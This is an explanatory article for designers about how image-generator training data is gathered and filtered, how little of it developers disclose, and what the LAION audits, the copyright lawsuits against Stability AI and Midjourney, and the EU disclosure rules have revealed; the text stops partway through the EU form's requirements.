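# Transparency of Training Data in Image Generators and What It Means for Designers

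## How image generators are trained and what knowing their sources would mean

An image generator is a model that makes or edits pictures from a text prompt or a reference image. Midjourney, OpenAI's GPT-Image and Microsoft's MAI-Image are commercial examples. A generator's developer is the company that trains it and offers it to others. Training data is everything the developer uses to set the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that turn a prompt into a picture. It consists mainly of images, but also includes captions, people's ratings and other material. In Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026) and Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), both companies tick the box for more than one billion training images.

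Source transparency is the extent to which outsiders can learn what the training data contained, where it came from and on what terms it was obtained. They can usually learn little about the data behind commercial generators. In *GPIC*, which presents an open collection of 100 million pictures, Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) remark that developers of leading models seldom publish their training details. Designers have more at stake than most users because they may sell the output to a client under a promise that it is original, and because the generator may have been trained partly on their own portfolios.

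### Learning by removing noise

Image generators are trained on image–caption pairs, each consisting of a picture and text that describes it. The training program adds random noise to the picture and has a neural network estimate that noise. It then compares the estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make the next estimate more accurate. *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, a 2025 text on the theory, likens the network to a "noise detective". To estimate the noise in a picture of a fox, the network's parameters must capture some of the statistical patterns in how foxes look, and the word "fox" in the caption narrows down what the original picture shows.

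*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) gave the basic loss, the measure of error that training pushes down:

$$L_{\text{simple}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\Big[\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\;t\big)\big\|^2\Big]$$

- $x_0$ is the clean training picture, written as a long list of numbers.
- $\epsilon$ is the noise, one random draw from a bell curve for each of those numbers.
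- $t$ is the noise step. Training picks it at random for each picture, so the network practises on light and heavy damage alike.
- $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the picture's variance left at step $t$. Each step $s$ adds a small amount of noise $\beta_s$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the factors $(1-\beta_s)$ up to $t$. It starts near 1 and falls towards 0.
- $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters.
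- The double bars with the square add up the squared errors, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages them over pictures, steps and noise.

When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, for instance, the network receives the picture at half strength with noise at about 0.87 strength on top.

That formula has no text in it. A text-to-image model takes the caption as a further input. *Mage-Flow* (2026), the unusually full report on a generator with 4 billion parameters, uses a close relative of the same loss:

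$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,\tau),t,\epsilon}\big[\|v_\theta(z_t,t,\tau)-(z-\epsilon)\|^2\big],\qquad z_t=(1-t)\,z+t\,\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $z$ is a compressed version of it, and $\tau$ is the caption, converted to numbers by a language model. The step $t$ now runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), and the network output $v_\theta$ estimates the direction from the noise back to the picture. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and follows these estimates back. The ordinary versions of Mage-Flow take 20 or 30 steps, and the fast ones take 4.

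Neither formula contains a term for the picture's creator, web address or licence. A creator's name can affect training only if it appears in the caption or is visible in the picture. Some training pictures have no caption. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA-Image*, trained a generator on about 220 million samples, more than 90% of them pictures without captions. A second model derived the guiding signal from the picture.

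### One illustration on its way into a model

Suppose an illustrator puts a poster of a fox reading under a lamp on a portfolio site. The illustrator's name is at the top of the page, the licence terms are at the bottom, and a small signature is in the corner of the picture. The alt text, a description in the page's code for people who cannot see the image, reads "Fox reading under a lamp, poster by", followed by the illustrator's name.

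Training an image generator starts with crawling, the automatic collection of material from websites. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes how the non-profit group LAION built its dataset from Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web. LAION extracted every image tag that had alt text and kept the picture's address and the alt text. It did not keep the page header or footer, so any licence terms there were lost. The dataset has a licence column, but LAION filled it in only where it found a Creative Commons licence in the image data. Every other entry is a question mark, whether the picture was marked "all rights reserved" or had no licence statement at all. Microsoft's crawler, Bingbot, also collects pictures and the alt text from their image tags. Microsoft says it leaves out sites that have opted out through robots.txt, a file of instructions to crawlers. A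 designer's opt-out therefore covers the pictures on her own portfolio site, but not copies on other sites, which have their own robots.txt files.

Most of the collected pairs are then discarded. In *LAION-5B*, which describes a later and larger collection, Beaumont (2022) reports that filtering by how well text and picture match cut more than 50 billion candidates to just under 6 billion. *Mage-Flow* went from roughly 10 billion raw pairs to about 1.3 billion, using filters for blur, visual appeal, unsafe content and watermarks. It lowers the maximum watermark score from 0.5 in early training to 0.05 in the last stage. The motive is output quality, since watermarked pictures can cause artefacts in what the model generates, according to the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025). But this filtering also removes pictures marked with their owner's name while keeping unmarked ones. For *MONET*,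 an open collection of 103.8 million pairs, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) also blocked stock-photo sites such as Shutterstock and Getty, and they warn that these exclusions do not amount to legal clearance.

The fox picture would probably pass a watermark filter despite the signature in its corner. Beaumont found it almost impossible to define clearly what counts as a watermark, and people disagreed about small transparent text at the bottom of a picture. A corner signature is a similar borderline case. The signature may still be lost in training, though, because Chen and colleagues cropped random squares from their pictures for the first stage, and these crops can easily miss a corner.

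By now the poster is also on the library's events page, and a wallpaper site has an enlarged copy. Developers remove duplicates to keep the data varied and to limit memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce a training image closely. *Mage-Flow* computes a fingerprint for each picture, groups those with a similarity above 0.9 and keeps the highest-quality one in each group. Aubin and colleagues use a threshold of 0.75 and keep the copy with the best resolution and aesthetic score. Neither rule favours the original or the credited copy, so if the wallpaper site has the sharper file, the dataset keeps that site's address instead of the portfolio's.

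An artist's name in the alt text could survive the earlier steps, but it is usually lost in recaptioning. Web alt text is often short, vague or wrong, so developers have a second model write new captions. *Lens* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to do so for about 800 million images. Chen and colleagues generated captions from the image content alone, but their captioning models also transcribe visible text, so a legible signature is the only credit with a decent chance of surviving. Aubin and colleagues print an example of source information being lost. The original caption of a plant diagram begins "31.3", which looks like a textbook figure number and would help anyone trying to find the book, but three of the four machine captions drop it. A respectable argument for dropping such details, which Chandrasegaran and colleagues point out, is that machine captions avoid republishing personally identifying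 language from the web, and that includes artists' names.

The model then trains on the fox image, possibly several times. *Mage-Flow* starts with 1.2 billion pairs at low resolution, then moves to subsets of 600 million, 300 million and finally 150 million, each cleaner than the one before.

Later tuning uses people's opinions. Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* (2026), which the company published under California's training-data law, lists human annotations, ratings and preferences among its training data. Usually, a person compares two generated pictures and picks one. If people prefer pictures influenced by the fox, tuning strengthens that influence, but the rating doesn't record the reason for their choice. Generated pictures can also become training data for the next model. About 13.8 million of the pictures in MONET were made by three other generators. Any influence the fox had on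 those generators enters MONET under the generators' software licence.

### Why nobody can read the sources off the finished model

Each training step slightly adjusts a great many of the model's parameters to reduce its error on one batch of pictures. The finished file stores the sum of these adjustments and has no separate entry for any one picture.

By rough arithmetic, a model would have little room to store the web addresses of its training pictures. Mage-Flow has 4 billion parameters and began with 1.2 billion pairs, a little over three parameters per pair. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, that leaves room for about six letters of an address. This is an average, and a model can hold some pictures in far more detail than others. A much bigger model would have more space, but training would still not fill it with addresses, because storing them does not lower the loss.

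Publishing a model's parameters does not make its sources public, because any list of those sources is in the developer's own files. Chen and colleagues released their parameters, training code and recipes in what they presented as full openness, yet they describe the pictures as coming from "web sources and curated image collections".

### Five levels of disclosure

A developer can say more or less about its data, and it helps to have a fixed scale for how much.

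1. *Nothing.* The developer gives no account of its data. Midjourney was here in December 2025, when Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report*, from a university centre that grades AI developers, recorded no information about how the company acquired data.
2. *Kinds of source.* The developer describes categories. Microsoft says its most-used domains are a blend of image hosts, social platforms, online shops and regional portals. Midjourney, in its 2026 summary, gets as far as .com, .org and .net.
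3. *Named datasets or websites.* The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) names Re-LAION, which LAION (2024) issued as a cleaned version of LAION-5B, as the material for an early training experiment.
4. *A list of items.* LAION-5B gives an address and a caption for each of its 5.85 billion pairs, so the illustrator can search it for the fox. The columns that Beaumont lists include neither creator nor licence.
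5. *A list of items with creators and rights.* Chandrasegaran and colleagues keep a licence name, a link to the licence and an attribution line for every picture in GPIC. They leave out the picture's own address. The pictures come from Flickr and Wikimedia, and the credit is presumably only as good as what the uploader entered.

A single document can disclose some sources in more detail than others. Microsoft names Wikipedia, describes its crawl by type, and keeps its data purchases confidential. Even when a dataset is named, its name may not show which images were used, because the data may have been filtered. In the MOSS-Image experiment, a filter kept 513 million of 1.18 billion records, so a picture chosen at random from the source collection had about a 43% chance of being in the filtered version.

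Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls for the main datasets and the most relevant domains, but explicitly does not require developers to disclose the specific works. A developer who complied in full would reach "named datasets or websites", the middle of the scale. Microsoft and Midjourney gave the answers in the list above when filling in this template.

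Labelling a picture as AI-made is separate from disclosing the generator's training data. A provenance record, which is information attached to a finished file about how and with what tool someone made it, can show that a poster came from Midjourney but not what Midjourney was trained on. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Efros and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes identifying which model produced a picture from identifying which training images influenced it. The word "watermark" can be confusing because it can mean either an owner's mark on a training picture or a developer's mark on an output.

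### Three positions for a designer

A designer using an image generator has to choose which one to use and avoid submitting work too close to someone else's. Knowing only what kinds of sources a generator was trained on is of little use for this. A list of the individual items in the training data would at least let the designer search for lookalikes.

As a supplier, the designer passes the result to a client, often with a warranty, a contractual promise that the work is original. In this role, the designer needs to know the terms on which the developer got its pictures, and developers disclose those terms for each picture only at the top level of the scale.

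A designer whose work a developer may have used wants to know whether a particular picture was in the training data. In its notice, the European Commission gives helping owners exercise their rights as a main purpose of the summary. But under the template, larger companies list only the top 10% of domains, ranked by the amount of content taken from them, so a portfolio site with forty pictures has little chance of appearing. If the same pictures were on a large hosting platform, the summary might list the platform, and the designer could learn from this that the picture was possibly in the data.

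One person can hold all three positions in the same week, and their interests in each can conflict. A full public list would let the illustrator find the fox, but it would also let a client look up whose pictures were used to train the generator that the illustrator used for the background.

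## What public datasets, leaks and court cases have shown

A public list of training pictures exists for one early family of image generators. LAION released the list, LAION-5B, in March 2022, and several developers trained on parts of it, so outsiders know much more about the generators of 2022 than about those of 2026. For the later ones, they rely on interviews, leaked files and, increasingly, what lawyers can force developers to disclose.

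### LAION-5B and the generators built on it

To filter its candidates from Common Crawl by how well picture and text matched, LAION used CLIP, an OpenAI model with two halves. One half converts a picture into a list of numbers and the other does the same for a text. LAION measured how well the two lists agreed by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(x,\tau)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(\tau)}{\|f(x)\|\;\|g(\tau)\|}$$

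Here $f(x)$ is the list for picture $x$ and $g(\tau)$ is the list for caption $\tau$. LAION kept pairs that scored at least 0.28 if the caption was in English, or at least 0.26 if it was in another language. The alt text "Fox reading under a lamp" would probably pass, while "final_v3" would probably fail. The score does not depend on who made the picture or whether the owner agreed to its use.

LAION published links, and each developer had to download the pictures itself. The list records what was at each address when Common Crawl visited, but links die and the files behind them can change, so a developer who downloaded a year later may have received something else, or nothing. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) calculated that for about $60 someone could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the older LAION-400M, or some 40,000 pictures.

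Stability AI is the best-documented user of LAION-5B. According to *Getty Images v Stability AI*, on the legal blog TechnoLlama, Stable Diffusion v1, v2 and SDXL were all trained on subsets of the dataset. The v1 documentation describes the training stages. Training began on the 2.3 billion pairs with English captions, moved to about 170 million high-resolution pictures, and ended on pictures at least 512 pixels on each side, with an estimated aesthetic score above 5 and an estimated watermark probability below 0.5. LAION had published those scores with the links, so anyone could apply the same filters and get nearly the same list. No large commercial developer offers anything comparable for a current generator.

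William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a law firm's reading of the English judgment discussed below, notes that Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion v2.0 from scratch, reusing none of the v1 parameters, with a new dataset and a different text encoder. A designer who finds her poster among the v1 training images therefore can't assume that v2 learned from it.

Google reported in a 2022 paper that it trained its Imagen model on about 400 million image-text pairs from LAION and 460 million from internal datasets, which it didn't list. Midjourney has told opposing lawyers that it filtered LAION-400M and LAION-5B to get a set of desirable images. In both cases, a search of LAION covers only part of the training data, and nobody outside the lawsuits knows how large that part is for Midjourney.

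### What people found when they searched it

In August 2022 the writer Andy Baio and the programmer Simon Willison put 12 million of the image entries used to train Stable Diffusion into a searchable database. Baio's write-up, *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images Used to Train Stable Diffusion's Image Generator*, gave the first reasonably good account of where the images came from. About 47% of the images in the sample came from only 100 domains, and 8.5% came from Pinterest. The painter Thomas Kinkade was the most frequent artist, with 9,268 images, and only three of the top 25 artists were still alive.

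Baio and Willison calculated these shares from the images with the highest aesthetic scores, about 0.5% of the 2.3 billion, rather than from a random sample. A filter for attractive pictures will favour sites that sell prints. Domains are also a poor guide to authorship. Pinterest users, for example, mostly post other people's work, so an illustrator who never opened an account there may have dozens of pictures listed under its domain.

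In September 2022, Spawning, a start-up co-founded by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, released Have I Been Trained, a search tool for all of LAION-5B. Users could type a name or upload a picture. The upload search compared the lists of numbers that CLIP uses to represent images, so it returned lookalikes as well as exact copies. An artist working under the name Lapine searched for her face and found photographs that her doctor had taken for her medical file in 2013. Nobody could say how they had reached the open web.

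A hit in a search of LAION's dataset proves that the picture's address was on the list. It doesn't prove that a particular model trained on the picture, because the link may have been dead when the developer downloaded the images, or the developer's filters may have removed it. A miss proves even less, because the picture may be listed under another site's address, such as a wallpaper site's, or be in another collection that no one can search. Still, a hit can be enough to start a lawsuit. The photographer Robert Kneschke found one of his pictures in the dataset and sued LAION itself in Hamburg. He lost in 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025, but he couldn't have brought the case if the dataset had been secret.

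In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that he suspected 3,226 entries in the LAION-5B dataset of leading to images of child sexual abuse. He used LAION's own safety scores to shortlist images, then compared these with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, without viewing any of the pictures. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of the entries. LAION withdrew the dataset within days. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 suspect links removed and about 5.5 billion pairs remaining. Models already trained on the old version stayed in circulation.

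Thiel could do this only because LAION had published its list. A company that crawls the same web and keeps its list private may have the same pictures, or may have filtered better, but no outsider can check. The company also avoids the scandal, which unfortunately gives developers a reason to keep their lists private.

### Later audits of open datasets

DataComp CommonPool, a 2023 collection of 12.8 billion image–caption pairs, also comes from Common Crawl. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined 0.1% of it and found passports, credit cards and more than 800 job application documents belonging to identifiable people. CommonPool's makers had blurred faces automatically, but the researchers estimated that the blurring missed about 102 million of them.

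*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) is more useful to a designer. It examines the same dataset for signs that owners had refused consent, and estimates that at least 122 million pairs, only about 1% of the collection, carry some copyright notice. Visible watermarks are more common, appearing on an estimated 9 to 13% of the pictures, or between 1.2 and 1.7 billion. Existing watermark detectors missed many of these. Among pictures from the 50 largest domains, 60% came from sites whose terms of service prohibit scraping.

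Owners mostly state their objections in places that a dataset of links and captions doesn't record, such as the licence terms at the bottom of an illustrator's page. A developer could therefore truthfully say that it removed everything marked as protected and still have kept most of the pictures whose owners objected. Terms of service don't always reflect the creator's wishes, though, since a hosting platform may ban scrapers for its own commercial reasons.

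The audits of CommonPool show what a large crawl collects before anyone filters it. CommonPool isn't a commercial generator's training set, so the audits don't reveal what Midjourney or OpenAI kept.

### An interview, a list of names and a stock library

In a September 2022 interview with Rob Salkowitz for *Forbes*, Midjourney's founder, David Holz, called its dataset "just a big scrape of the Internet" and said that the company used published open datasets. Asked whether Midjourney had sought consent from living artists or for work under copyright, he said no, adding that there was no practical way to get a hundred million images and know where they came from.

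Holz's answer is strong evidence that Midjourney didn't ask permission, because he was the head of the company and was admitting something against its interest. It is weak evidence on everything else. He named no websites or artists, so his answer reaches the "kinds of source" level on the five-level scale. It also predates version 4 of the model, which came out in November 2022.

The list of artists' names linked to Midjourney is easy to misread as a list of artists whose work trained it. In *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025), Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarises the artists' allegation that Midjourney published a list of artists whose styles its models could emulate, including several of the plaintiffs. The version in the court file has about 4,700 names. In January 2024 a spreadsheet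 of about 16,000 names circulated online, and press coverage presented it as a list of the artists whose work had trained Midjourney.

The list of styles suggests that someone at Midjourney wanted the generator to respond to those names, or had checked that it did. If a generator can imitate an illustrator fairly well when given their name, some captions in its training data probably contained that name, because the training formula has no other place for it. But the list doesn't include any training pictures, their web addresses or how many there were. A staff member may have copied names from an encyclopaedia, and the data may have contained hundreds of pictures by an artist who isn't listed. Cisneros also treated the list and the training data as separate matters. In her view, the claim over the list depends on whether it gave the impression that the artists endorsed Midjourney, regardless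 of what the training data contained.

Adobe marketed Firefly as the safe alternative because it was a licensed-only generator, meaning one whose developer says it used only licensed, openly licensed or public-domain material. In April 2024 Rachel Metz and Brody Ford reported for Bloomberg, in *Adobe's "Ethical" Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images*, that about 5% of the images used to train Firefly were AI-made, some of them with Midjourney. Contributors had uploaded these images to Adobe Stock, the company's picture library, which Adobe used to train Firefly. Adobe confirmed that a small share of the training images was AI-made and said that every submission goes through moderation to keep out trademarks, recognisable characters and references to artists' names.

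Bloomberg's report doesn't show that Adobe lacked a licence. The contributor who uploaded a Midjourney picture had presumably accepted Adobe's terms, but couldn't license the work of the unnamed artists whose pictures had shaped Midjourney. Licences cover files, and artists' work can influence one generator through another without the artists' own files changing hands. A designer who chose Firefly to avoid scraped pictures therefore didn't avoid their influence entirely, though the 5% figure doesn't measure how much remained. The report also describes Firefly as it was in early 2024, and Adobe has released newer models since.

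### Andersen v. Stability AI

Lawsuits can reveal information that interviews and leaks don't. In the United States, each side must give the other relevant evidence before trial, in a stage called discovery. In a case about training an image generator, that evidence includes the training images.

The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023, and later added Runway as a defendant. It was the first copyright class action against makers of image generators, according to *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) by PayAuthors, a site that tracks such cases. The artists want to represent everyone in their position, which they estimate to be millions of people.

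In August 2024 Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the artists' case go ahead (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss*, 2024). The copyright claims against Midjourney survived because the artists had plausibly alleged that their works were in the LAION datasets. LAION's openness helped them at this early stage because they could check the datasets for their works.

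The same reliance on LAION later worked against the artists. In 2025 they asked for every dataset Midjourney had used, including material from what their complaint called "private data partners". Cisneros refused in June because she read the complaint as accusing Midjourney only of copying works in the LAION datasets, which made pictures from elsewhere irrelevant.

The artists' second argument concerned fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying. One factor in fair use is how much of a work the copier took. The artists expected Midjourney to say that their pictures were a tiny share of its data, and they wanted the whole collection to rebut this. Cisneros answered that courts compare the part taken with the artist's whole work, not with the size of the copier's collection. She said that if the artists needed the size and sources of the other data, they could send Midjourney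 a targeted written question. They could also ask for the collection again if they could explain concretely how the content of the other datasets would rebut a fair-use defence.

Artists need to see the training data to know what to put in their complaint, but they can only get access to data the complaint already covers. They have partly overcome this problem. MLex's *Artists add proposed classes to US copyright lawsuit against Runway AI, others* (2026) reports that they filed a third amended complaint in February 2026 that covers more datasets.

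By then they had a great deal of material. The parties listed it in the *Joint Case Management Statement* (Saveri, Botwinick and colleagues, 2026), which lawyers for all sides signed in January:

- Midjourney had handed over what it regarded as the relevant training data, on hard drives and through Google's cloud service.
- Runway had supplied more than 60 terabytes of LAION-5B data.
- Stability AI had given access to about 100 terabytes.
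- DeviantArt said that it had no relevant LAION data at all.

If a small web picture takes 50 to 100 kilobytes, 60 terabytes can hold about 0.6 to 1.2 billion of them, so Runway probably held only part of LAION-5B. DeviantArt built its generator, DreamUp, on Stable Diffusion. A company that builds on someone else's model may never have held any of the training pictures, so it may honestly tell a designer who asks about its sources that it doesn't know.

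The artists objected to the data Stability AI delivered, which they said consisted of more than 260,000 storage objects with no inventory and no explanation of which files belonged to which model. The objects average nearly 400 megabytes, so each presumably contains thousands of pictures. Stability AI replied that it had supplied the data as it keeps them in the ordinary course of business, and that the artists had never properly asked for a "roadmap". If the company does keep its data this way, its own staff may need some effort to determine whether a given picture went into a given model. The artists also told the court that they were struggling to find a machine-learning expert willing to testify.

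How Midjourney chose its training pictures remains in dispute. The artists wanted the name, purpose and cut-off score of each filter. They argued that a watermark filter, for example, would show that Midjourney could recognise pictures that someone owned. Midjourney answered that their question had not mentioned filters, and called their account of the watermark filter misleading. The law firm McKool Smith reported in early 2026 that the court had ruled against the artists on several discovery issues, including a request for an order against Midjourney.

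After nearly four years, the case has established that certain companies held LAION data and roughly how much, but not that training on it was unlawful. Cisneros called that an open question in 2025, and it will stay open in this case for some time. PayAuthors reports that on 28 September 2026 Orrick postponed until 29 September 2027 the hearing on whether the case can proceed as a class action and whether either side should win without a trial. He added, "I do not expect to grant any further continuances." There is no trial date.

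### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, the stock-photo agency, sued Stability AI in London, and its case was the first to reach judgment. The two sides disputed little about the facts of the training data. Stability AI accepted from the start that LAION's list contained links to Getty's websites, so some Getty pictures had gone into the training data, as TechnoLlama explains. Getty said there were millions. An admission by the developer, supported by a public dataset, is about as firm as evidence of training gets.

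The court never ruled on whether Stability AI's training was lawful. Getty dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI sued by image library for intellectual property infringement in training models* (2025). British copyright law applies to copying done in Britain, and Stability AI had rented computers from Amazon in other countries. Getty also dropped its copyright claims over the generator's outputs. Discussions of source transparency seldom consider where training took place, although the location kept the central question out of this case.

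The remaining claim was secondary infringement, under a British rule against importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" of a work. Getty argued that the model itself was such a copy. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this in the High Court in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), on 4 November. She held that the parameters of Stable Diffusion are not infringing copies, according to Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That fits the way training works, but it leaves open whether the result would be the same for a model shown to have memorised a photograph.

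Getty won a narrow point on trade marks because some outputs of early versions contained its watermarks. A generator that draws a stock agency's watermark across an invented football match has almost certainly learned from many watermarked pictures. A generator that doesn't draw watermarks may still have learned from such pictures, and stricter filtering of watermarked pictures leaves less evidence of the training data in its outputs.

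The British case is still under appeal. In November 2026, Getty asked the Court of Appeal to find Stability AI liable for copyright infringement after all, as the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that week. Because Getty abandoned its training claim, even a complete victory would not settle whether training in Britain needs a licence.

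Getty filed a separate suit in California in August 2025, where the place of training is less of an obstacle. AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Judge Trina Thompson denied most of Stability AI's request to dismiss the case. She dismissed only a claim under the US law on copyright information attached to works, and the rest can move on to discovery.

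### Disney v. Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, Warner Bros. followed in September, and the court has joined the two cases. In the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), an early filing in which both sides set out their positions, the studios accuse Midjourney of copying their works without permission "in order to train and fine tune" its model. Midjourney's overall defence is fair use.

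The studios' lawyers can expect far more data than the artists have seen. On 29 September 2026 Magistrate Judge Joel Richlin signed an order on how Midjourney must deliver it, entry 212 in the court's docket. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) sets out the terms, which amount to this procedure:

1. Midjourney identifies every storage location that holds image or video datasets used to train its image models v4 to v8 and its video model.
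2. It confirms in writing that those locations hold all of the data.
3. It copies everything to cloud storage that the studios' outside lawyers and experts control and that Midjourney can't enter. The copy includes the captions, the metadata and any embedding vectors that Midjourney has kept.
4. It supplies a manifest, an inventory of what it has delivered.
5. A named person declares under penalty of perjury that Midjourney left nothing out. The studios may question that person under oath.

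The two sides share the costs of transfer and storage. They wrote the terms together, so the judge was approving an agreement, not overruling Midjourney's objections. The agreement grew out of Midjourney's decision in November 2025 to answer a written question about its training data by delivering the data itself. Rule 33(d) lets a party respond this way when the other side can find the answer in the records. Given the number of pictures, this may have been the only practical answer.

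The captions in the delivery can show whether Midjourney trained the model to connect the words "Darth Vader" with pictures of him. The metadata may include the web address each picture came from. Embedding vectors, which are lists of numbers like the ones CLIP makes, let an expert start from one film still and find all the images that resemble it. The manifest and the sworn declaration address the problem the artists had with Stability AI, where nobody could say what the material contained or whether it was complete.

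The order covers only vectors that Midjourney "retained". If the company discarded the web addresses years ago, the studios will get pictures with no record of where they came from. The order does not decide whether the training was lawful.

In Andersen, the same company faced the same kind of accusation but had to give the artists only its LAION data, whereas it must give the studios everything behind five generations of its model. The scope differed because the artists had tied their complaint to LAION, while the studios complained of training on their works in general. How much a lawsuit reveals about a generator therefore depends a good deal on how a lawyer words the complaint, and on whether the plaintiffs have the money to store and search what they receive.

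Midjourney has sought information about how the studios train their own models. It argues that if they train them on other people's work, this is evidence that the industry regards such training as fair. In mid-June 2026 the court mostly refused its request. According to *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026), the studios need to show only how they developed or trained, or considered training, consumer generators featuring the works in the case, and tools for internal use are exempt. Grant (2026), in *Midjourney strikes back*, reported for The Art Newspaper that Midjourney asked for a review of the ruling on 29 June. The studios' lead lawyer had earlier called its demands a "fishing expedition". A film studio that commissions designers may well have its own internal generator, and this case is now unlikely to reveal what that generator was trained on.

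Midjourney and the studios also disagree about whether the company is liable for its users' actions. Midjourney wants the court to dismiss the studios' claim of contributory infringement because of a Supreme Court ruling from March 2026. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the studios oppose this. Even if the court dismissed that claim, the accusation that Midjourney itself copied films and cartoons for training would remain.

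### Why the lawyers' copy stays private

Evidence handed over in discovery goes to the opposing lawyers, not the court, so it doesn't enter the public file. A protective order usually limits who may see it and forbids any use outside the case. A lawyer who posted Midjourney's dataset online, or searched it for a friend's illustrations, would risk serious sanctions.

In lawsuits over training data, the lawyers' own clients often can't see the data. According to the *Joint Case Management Statement*, the parties in Sarah Andersen's lawsuit asked the court in January 2026 to approve a new label, "Highly Confidential – Outside Counsel's Eyes Only". Under labels of this kind, neither a company's own employees nor the artists get access.

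The rules for inspecting training data vary between lawsuits. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After Disney sues Midjourney, Sarah Andersen seeks all datasets used by Midjourney* (2025), a post on a blog that follows AI lawsuits, reports that lawyers suing the AI company Anthropic over books had to view the datasets at Anthropic. The blog found no such requirement for Midjourney's data in the Andersen case. The studios' arrangement is even more generous, because their experts can work on a full copy at their own pace.

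Developers have a fair argument for keeping their training data secret. The choice of pictures is a large part of what distinguishes one generator from another, and a competitor would learn a lot from it. The audits of LAION and CommonPool also give reason to think that publishing a raw crawl would expose private photographs and identity documents a second time. But neither point explains why a developer couldn't answer an illustrator's question about a single picture.

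Some of the material may still become public. Lawyers file evidence with their requests to a judge, and the public can read it unless the judge agrees to seal it. In practice, the public sees only parts of it. When the artists and Midjourney argued about filters in December 2025, for example, the description of the watermark filter was blacked out in the public version. The public may eventually learn from expert reports and rulings how many of the plaintiffs' works were in the data. In Andersen, this is most likely to happen around the hearing in September 2027. If the parties settle before then, the several hundred terabytes of data will probably be returned to the developer or deleted, as protective orders usually require, and the public will have learned almost nothing from them.

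### Old models and few defendants

LAION-5B contains nothing that first appeared online after its release in early 2022, and the cleaned version only removed links. A designer who began publishing in 2023 will find none of her work in it. Her work may still have been used for training, because the generators her clients use now were trained on later collections.

The lawsuits are newer but involve a narrow group of companies. The defendants in Andersen are Stability AI, Midjourney, Runway and DeviantArt. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) describes a claim over about 104,000 licensed car photographs against three of the four and Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. In October 2026, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt argued that training was fair use, that the outputs copy only a photographic "look", and that EVOX had sued too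 late. The last argument might also be a problem for other owners, because American copyright law generally allows three years to sue. The public lists that help owners discover a use may also start that period, since a developer can say that anyone could have searched LAION in 2022.

Several visual artists are suing Google over Imagen. None of these cases concerns OpenAI's GPT-Image or Microsoft's MAI-Image, and no leak has exposed their image data as LAION's files exposed Stable Diffusion's. Even the material delivered in Disney v. Midjourney covers versions only up to v8, so a later version could have been trained on different pictures. For most generators designers use today, the only account of the training data is what the developer has chosen, or been legally required, to publish.

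## What developers declare about their training data

Two laws now require developers to publish an account of their training data. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires them to fill in a European Commission form, while California's AB 2013 requires them to post a statement on their websites in any format. Both laws rely on developers to describe their own data, and neither requires them to list individual images.

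### What the EU form requires

The EU duty covers every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including those that release it free under an open licence. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, text-to-image models count as general-purpose if their training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, a threshold that a small generator may not reach.

For new models, the duty began on 2 August 2025, and the developer should publish the summary by the day the model reaches the EU market. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

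The developer first gives the overall size of its data by ticking a band: fewer than 1 million images, 1 million to 1 billion, or more than 1 billion. The top band has no ceiling, so a developer with 1.1 billion pictures and one with 50 billion tick the same box. They may also leave out "dynamic" datasets, which keep changing. The rest of the form deals with sources, and the detail it requires depends heavily on the kind of source:

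- For public datasets, the developer must name and link every "large" one. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type (images, for instance) that the developer used, measured after filtering.
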